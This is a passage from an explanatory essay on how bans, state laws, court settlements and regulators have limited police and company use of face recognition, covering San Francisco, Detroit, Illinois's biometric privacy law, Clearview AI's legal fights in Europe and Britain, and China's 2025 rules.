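Police in some cities with bans asked other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, though the force said none had produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had done the same at least 13 times. These are small numbers for large police forces, so the bans probably prevented most of the searches officers would otherwise have run. But the cities' own oversight did not uncover the requests, and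 there may have been others.

A city ban also binds only the city government, so it does not stop state police or federal agencies. Immigration agents, for example, can use Mobile Fortify in San Francisco as freely as anywhere else. Congress has never passed a general law on police face recognition.

Several legislatures have weakened their limits on face recognition or let them lapse. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's specific permission, but in 2022 it allowed them to use it with restrictions. New Orleans relaxed its ban the same year, and its police then broke the looser rules too. Vermont added an exception to its ban for investigations of child sexual abuse, and California's three-year ban on the technology in police body cameras expired. Hartzog and Selinger want a ban because they expect weaker rules to erode, but these bans eroded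 as well. The bans in San Francisco and Boston, however, have each lasted more than five years.

### Warrants, corroboration and the Detroit settlement

By the start of 2025, about 15 American states had laws restricting police use of face recognition. Montana generally requires a warrant before a face recognition search. Massachusetts requires a court order, except in situations such as emergencies. In Maine, police need probable cause to believe that the unidentified person committed a serious crime, and must ask another agency to run the search. Maryland limits searches to listed crimes and bars police from making an arrest based on a match alone.

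These laws address different problems. A warrant requirement limits which searches police may run, so it protects protesters and people suspected of trivial offences, but it does little for an innocent person who looks like the perpetrator of a serious crime. A judge would probably have approved the search that led police to Robert Dillon, for example. A rule requiring police to corroborate a match is more relevant to such cases, but an ordinary version might not have helped Dillon either, because the investigator could have cited the restaurant manager's identification.

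In June 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit brought by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. Officers now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they may put that person's photo in a lineup. The police also agreed to train officers on the software's weaknesses and to review cases since 2017 in which they had used it to get an arrest warrant.

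Detroit police ran about 70 searches in the first half of 2020 and nine in 2025, which suggests that they took the agreement's rules seriously. However, earlier restrictions and bad publicity may explain some of the drop, and nobody has published an estimate of how many offenders the police missed by searching less. The agreement also covers only Detroit, and a federal court can enforce it for only four years, until 2028, unless a judge extends that period.

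### Illinois and Clearview AI

Illinois has had the most success against companies, because its law lets ordinary people sue them. Under the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must get written consent before it collects someone's face template. People can claim $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. The total can be very large for a company with millions of users. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over its photo-tagging feature. The law does not apply to government agencies, but it has affected the police through one of their suppliers.

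Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission, and sells searches of them mainly to police. In 2022 it settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. It agreed to permanently stop selling most private companies in the United States access to its database, and not to sell access to any Illinois public body, including the police, until 2027.

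A separate class action against Clearview ended in a settlement in March 2025. Because the company could not afford the damages, the settlement gave the people whose photos it had collected a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million at the time, so they now benefit financially if Clearview sells more searches of their faces.

European regulators have imposed larger penalties on Clearview, with less effect. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the company more than €90 million in total and ordered it to stop collecting their residents' pictures. Clearview has no European office and argues that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint, saying that Clearview had largely ignored the regulators. The EU's AI Act now bans building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately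 scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. European authorities will find this ban just as hard to enforce against a company with no assets there to seize.

Clearview AI is contesting a £7.5 million fine that the ICO imposed in 2022, along with an order to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both in 2023, a higher tribunal sided with the ICO in 2025, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026. The case concerns how far data protection law reaches beyond Europe's borders, according to Crane (2026) in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*. The law can cover a foreign company whose work relates to monitoring people's behaviour. Clearview argues that its technology does not do this and that having to delete the data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

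Clearview's customers search for a face to find out where a person has been, whom they know and what they have done. That is hard to tell apart from monitoring, though Clearview has a point that a search engine does not follow anyone around. If deleting British faces really would threaten the whole business, that suggests the company cannot reliably separate them from other faces, and so could not honour a national ban even if it wanted to.

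Regulators have found it easier to punish Clearview's customers than Clearview itself. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the company's software without a legal basis. It also ordered the police to train staff and, where possible, to tell people whose data they had sent to Clearview. Clearview has defeated larger fines by arguing that foreign laws do not apply to it, an argument that a police force cannot make about its own country's law.

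### China's rules of 2025

China has also restricted private face recognition, in rules that took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations generally need separate consent to process someone's face, must offer another way to prove identity if it would serve the same purpose, and may not put face recognition devices in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. Those that hold the face data of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities. This gives customers some protection from hotels, shops and housing companies that used to insist on a scan. But the rules allow cameras in public places for public security, and the police ministry helped to write them. Xinjiang residents tracked by police cameras have no independent regulator to complain to.
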